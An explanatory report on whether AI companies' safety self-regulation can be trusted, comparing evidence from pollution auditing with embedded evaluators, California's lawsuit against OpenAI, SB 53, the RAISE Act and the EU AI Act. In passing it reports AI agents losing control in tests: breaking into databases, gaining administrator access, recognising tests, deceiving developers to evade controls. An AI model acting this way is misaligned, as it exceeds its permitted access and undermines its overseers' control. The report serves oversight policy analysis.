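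*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases their plants reported to the government. Members did not cut their pollution any faster than non-members, and by some measures they cut it more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

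Lenox (2004) explains why in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. As with nuclear plants, one company's accident hurts the whole industry, so a member can save money by cutting corners and leave the others to bear much of the cost. Companies with poor records also have the most to gain from joining a programme that makes them look responsible.

The whole industry was getting cleaner, so without the comparison with non-members, the programme would have got the credit. Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Membership was voluntary, however, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture.

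The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that they need impartial checks, often by third parties. The nuclear industry's own inspectors fit this description in the 1980s, when the insurer required their reports. AI companies' safety frameworks are closer to the early Responsible Care, since each company makes its own promises and no other company could penalise xAI for dropping its thresholds.

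### Which companies keep their promises

Some companies do keep promises to police themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studies American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to self-policing in return for lighter penalties. The paper examines which plants then improved.

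Plants were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because a company under threat will agree to almost anything. Plants with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations. strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies* reports that an earlier paper by the same two researchers found a similar difference between companies with good and bad records.

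If the same holds for AI, safety commitments deserve the most trust when they come from companies that already behave well under close watch. A promise made while prosecutors are preparing a case against the company deserves less. Because these plants chose whether to make the commitment, the study is better evidence of which plants kept their promises than of what the promises caused.

### What carries over to AI

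The incentive of a checker who depends on the company being checked is the finding that applies best to AI companies. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and OpenAI's four outside evaluators work there by agreement. Neither arrangement is evidence that anyone has distorted a report. But the Gujarat auditors had certificates, a limit on how long they could serve one client, and the threat of losing their licence, and they still falsely passed 29% of readings. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation and cooling-off periods for AI auditors, both similar to those safeguards. The Gujarat trial is evidence for the stronger remedy that Kofman and Lawarree's model points to, in which someone other than the company assigns the auditors and sometimes sends a second team.

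Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Each plant there needed about three days of visits, and any certified firm could do the job. Few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and learning one company's systems takes time. Duflo and colleagues recognise the same problem in financial auditing and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. They accept that auditors in a small market have more reputation to lose, but note that in the United States, reports have not stayed reliable without oversight even in very concentrated markets.

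The trial's findings also apply more to outside evaluators than to a company's own staff, since a Responsible Scaling Officer can't be chosen by lot. A regulator could appoint or approve a company's head of audit, much as the Federal Aviation Administration once appointed individual Boeing engineers, but none of these studies tested that.

### Why a model is harder to check than a chimney

The limit for smoke particles in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If an auditor reported 140 and a college measured 300 ten days later, the auditor had probably cheated, and the regulator knew what to do about the plant. There is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model. Two tests that compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor gave opposite results, and paying evaluators for matching a second team would have provided no basis for preferring either one.

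Much of what an AI company tells its safety committee can still be checked the way the colleges checked the auditors. In the six-week case, a second team could check whether the slides match the test results and whether the failure listed as fixed still occurs. The trial suggests that paying for accuracy would help with those questions. It gives little guidance on whether a safeguard that fails in a third of the tests makes release too dangerous, which is where management would most want to get its way.

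Advance notice is a problem for both plant audits and tests of AI models. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits with the plants, which could have run their filters harder on those days. The colleges avoided this by visiting unannounced. A model that can recognise a test is harder to surprise, because it may be able to tell from the visit itself that it is being tested.

### A hold worth billions

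The sums in Gujarat were much smaller than those in the six-week case. Each plant had less than about $2 million of capital, and the difference between an auditor's best and worst pay was 17,500 rupees, or about $350, per audit. In the six-week case, launching on time is worth $400 million to the company. If it were willing to spend 1% of that on future contracts for an evaluator who agreed with it, the evaluator would stand to gain $4 million. To compete, a bonus for accuracy would have to be far larger than Gujarat's, and the evaluator would have to believe that a lenient report would probably be discovered.

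The plants also faced a different choice from an AI company's. A textile mill could install better equipment and keep selling cloth, but a safety hold stops a company from selling its new product while a rival sells a similar one. None of these studies included an inspector who asked a company to delay a launch. The Gujarat auditors could not shut down a plant themselves. The threat of a shutdown came from the regulator, which had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial.

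An experiment of this kind also could not easily measure the effect on catastrophic accidents, which matters most with AI. Researchers can sample every plant's waste water each season, but a dozen AI companies would hopefully have too few such accidents to compare. Trials could still show whether evaluators report honestly, though that honesty might not last. The Gujarat trial ran for two years, and the researchers warned that the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

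The closest evidence for companies with billions at stake is Ellul and Yerramilli's study of bank risk officers, who were not randomly assigned.

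## What outside enforcement now reaches AI companies

The regulator in Gujarat could demand a factory's pollution figures and, if they were bad enough, cut off its electricity. No single American body has both powers over an AI company. State attorneys general can demand documents but need a court to stop anything, and outside evaluators can work inside the companies only with their consent. New state laws rely on disclosure and small fines. The European Union comes closest, because since August 2026 it has been able to fine the developer of a powerful model and restrict the model's sale.

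### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

OpenAI could not easily have restructured in October 2025 over the objections of the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, or California, where it has its headquarters. Both oversee charitable assets, and either could have sued to block the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions to protect the charity's assets and prioritize safety.

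The agreements turned OpenAI's policy on its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) into a commitment to two states. The committee must belong to the nonprofit, and it can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, so it could not quietly abolish the committee.

If the committee ordered the six-week delay and Altman released the model on Friday anyway, an attorney general could ask a court to hold OpenAI to its commitments. But the attorney general would first have to learn of the order, and the committee keeps its proceedings confidential. The agreements also do little if the committee never asks for a delay.

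Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so attorneys general have no charity to protect there. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to make its directors respect the company's public purpose. In a listed company, owning $2 million in shares is enough to sue. A small fund could therefore take Anthropic to court over a reckless release, although the release would probably have raised the value of the fund's shares.

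### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company in San Francisco. The suit grew out of the attack on Hugging Face, and its claims remain allegations until a court decides. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. He also alleges that its agents entered foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

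According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The number is still evidence of what a subpoena can do, because it came from OpenAI's answers to an official with the legal power to demand them.

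That power has limits. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in October, and OpenAI said it would provide information about the incident and its response. The complaint alleges that the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and describes the reply as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, an attorney general with subpoena power had received less information about OpenAI's incidents than the company's own safety staff could presumably have looked up easily.

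The state claims that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, in breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. Bonta wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the suit would force the company to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place.

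The penalty depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If each misleading statement that reached a customer counted, the total could be far larger. In a California case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, an appeal court in 2022 upheld a penalty of about $302 million, or $1,250 for each of some 240,000 misleading communications. That case took almost four years to reach a judgment, long enough for an AI company to release about a dozen major models.

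OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found. He said the company had made an extensive and open effort to address it and would keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, which supports his point that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but this does not answer the claim that OpenAI's own assurances were misleading. No court had ruled on either claim by 17 November.

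The suit could matter most to safety staff through the evidence it produces. Both sides in a lawsuit can demand internal messages and question witnesses under oath, which is how Sutskever's account of Altman's dismissal came out in Musk's case. An executive who overrides a written objection now has to consider that a state's lawyers may read it in three years. The suit could also discourage companies from making safety promises. If a company can be sued for falling short of its promises, its lawyers will want it to make fewer of them and to use more clauses that begin "we may".

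A court could hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order about testing environments, a threat that no internal rule carries. The order would not give reviewers any more say over releases.

### The White House Accord

Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported that month.

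The Accord gives nobody the power to demand a document or stop a release, and it sets no penalty. It has still had some effect. OpenAI presents its embedded evaluators as part of its commitments under the Accord, and Anthropic cited the Accord when it announced its own. Perhaps both companies would have admitted evaluators without it, since Amodei and Altman had promised to do so two weeks earlier.

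### What the embedded evaluators may see and say

METR and Redwood Research tried an early version of the arrangement at OpenAI in July and August, under terms that let them publish only a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees offices, company computers and access to its internal systems. OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on the day California sued it.

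| | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, records and tools for each agreed question; Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides |
| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names |
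| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute a redaction in public | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material; Apollo and Transluce can say how this affected their conclusions |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings | Apollo and Transluce control their own conclusions; Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Power to stop work | None | None |

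The Anthropic terms come mainly from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, but the fixed redaction categories and the encouragement to staff come from Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic, while SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Because these terms are negotiated, they can get worse in the next contract.

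OpenAI's rule about staff conversations is the most important one for anybody hoping to learn of an override. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that management ignored a request for a six-week delay. If Apollo could not establish this independently, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the report, but not what the engineer had said. The evaluators must also tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list.

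A further problem is that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce will do useful work, but none of them has the job of checking whether management followed its reviewers' advice. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives Apollo's task as finding out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. METR will examine one very large training run for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar faults.

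Even so, the Transluce pilot could strengthen the internal committee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the SSC will receive the complete findings without redactions, including those about models the public may not hear of. Evaluators can also take disputes over access directly to the committee. Its members, who have the formal power to halt a release, would then get information that management had not summarised for them. On Aghion and Tirole's account, this is more useful than another briefing. But the pilot lasts only six weeks from early December, so it will cover a small part of what the committee must decide.

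### Altman's pledge

In September Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who could read them might find an objection that nobody had put in a report.

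OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for admitting them when nobody was forcing it to. He also notes that its announcement mentions the Accord but not Altman's pledge, which he takes as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge. By the end of November, OpenAI had not yet done what Altman promised.

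OpenAI's reasons for restricting access are not all self-serving. Evaluators who move between rival companies could carry secrets from one to another. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company agreed not to withhold data merely because it was unfavourable. But OpenAI decides what counts as a security risk or a trade secret, and the evaluators would struggle to dispute a decision about something they have not seen.

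### Two reviews of Anthropic

METR had no enforcement power, but it spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews, under an arrangement older than the embedded one, and published its findings on 5 November, two weeks before the share sale. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also said that the public version of the risk report understated how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

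An outsider had publicly questioned a company's reading of its own safety rule. No AI company's internal reviewers are on record as having done that while still employed. But this challenge came 113 days after the date in question, or about one release cycle.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the evaluators write that it removed most of the evidence they found most informative. They could still state their main conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would have shown rivals how to go faster, which would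 make the danger worse. His argument is plausible, but a company that only wanted to keep its methods secret could make it too. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, which is easier because METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it does accept access and free use of the models and needs both for its other research.

An outside group can depend on a company without being paid by it. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves its staff and can decline to renew the arrangement. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

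Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But companies still choose their own evaluators, the same arrangement that did so much damage in Gujarat. California legislators have worked on this problem. SB 813, introduced in 2025, began as a proposal for the attorney general to approve private bodies that would certify developers, and AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors.

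### Laws that depend on disclosure

Statutes apply to AI companies whether or not the companies agree to them. Current statutes aimed at the most capable models mostly require developers to write down how they manage risk and report it to the public or the state.

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from | Highest penalty | Protection for staff who report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Safety staff may not suffer retaliation; large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel |
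| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None of its own; the state's general labour law applies |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU whistleblower law, from August 2026 |
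| EU code of practice, Commitment 8 | Assign responsibility for risk and give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power | On signing, from 2025 | None of its own, but signatories use the code to show that they comply with the Act | Signatories promise not to retaliate |

SB 53 makes a company's own framework legally binding, as Braithwaite wanted, but no regulator approves the framework beforehand. The law's effect depends on the framework's wording. If a framework says that a named officer must sign before a release, launching without the signature breaks the law. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let leadership reject its advisory group's recommendations, so an executive who did that would have complied.

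The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which could reveal danger from a model before its release. The law's duty to report incidents is narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that broke into a database and hurt nobody might not meet either description, so most of the 80 incidents in California's complaint could have gone unreported without breaking this rule. The complaint's title page cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than this one, although an unfair competition claim can also rest on a breach of another statute.

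The EU has the strongest formal powers. The European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A fine of 3% of turnover could deter an override in the six-week case if punishment were likely enough. But these powers are new, and a company could launch in the United States first and in Europe later. They also mainly cover models on the European market, so they are better suited to regulating a release than a research run in San Francisco.

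Commitment 8 goes further into a company's internal arrangements than the American laws do. It calls for a board committee or another independent body to oversee risk, and for the executive who monitors risk to be separate from research and product development. It also lists computing power, which OpenAI's Superalignment team complained of lacking, among the resources that risk staff need. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this commitment.

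### Who can safely report an override

None of these rules requires a company to tell anyone when management overrules its safety reviewers. The news would usually have to come from an employee, so protections for employees who report it matter a great deal.

SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

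Outside evaluators are not on that list, so this section would not protect an employee who took a concern to METR. One of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed says his job required him to do that. A product engineer who notices that the safety team never saw a new model may not count as safety staff, though California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported a suspected breach of the law to the state. Commitment 8 is a company promise that covers any worker who gives the authorities information about serious risks. EU law backs it, but would probably be of little use to someone employed in San Francisco.

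### The six-week delay, override by override

If the chief executive overrules the committee and ships on Friday, OpenAI would break its commitments to two attorneys general, provided the committee had ordered the delay rather than requested it. Anthropic would breach SB 53 if it launched without a signature that its framework required. METR might discover the breach at Anthropic, because METR's terms cover the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's evaluators would probably not learn of an overruling unless an approved employee mentioned it and the company confirmed it.

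SB 53 requires a public report for a new or substantially modified model, so a company can avoid the report by calling a new model an update only if the change is small. Outsiders could compare the report with the model they can use. Bypassing inspection is much easier with a model that stays inside the company, because the public has nothing to compare and Transluce may not publish.

Of the ways a company can override its safety inspectors, rewriting the rule is the most likely to become public. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A board that raised the acceptable failure rate from 10% to 40% a week before launch could still wait to publish the change until the model had been on sale for three weeks. The EU's code also asks signatories to explain each change and give the AI Office the updated framework,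 but neither the code nor SB 53 requires anyone to approve the change.

Outside enforcement would give almost no help to reviewers denied enough time, like the committee that received 300 pages on Thursday evening. Commitment 8 is the only rule here that calls for adequate resources, and the AI Office would have to ask how long the committee had been given. A lawsuit could reveal the emails, but perhaps only years later. Outside evaluators could help by sending the committee their own findings, if they happened to be studying the same model.

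Moving the officer into the product team is retaliation only if the company did it because of what she reported to someone the law recognises. The company can usually give another reason, such as streamlining. She could sue and might win, but someone else would review the next release in the meantime.
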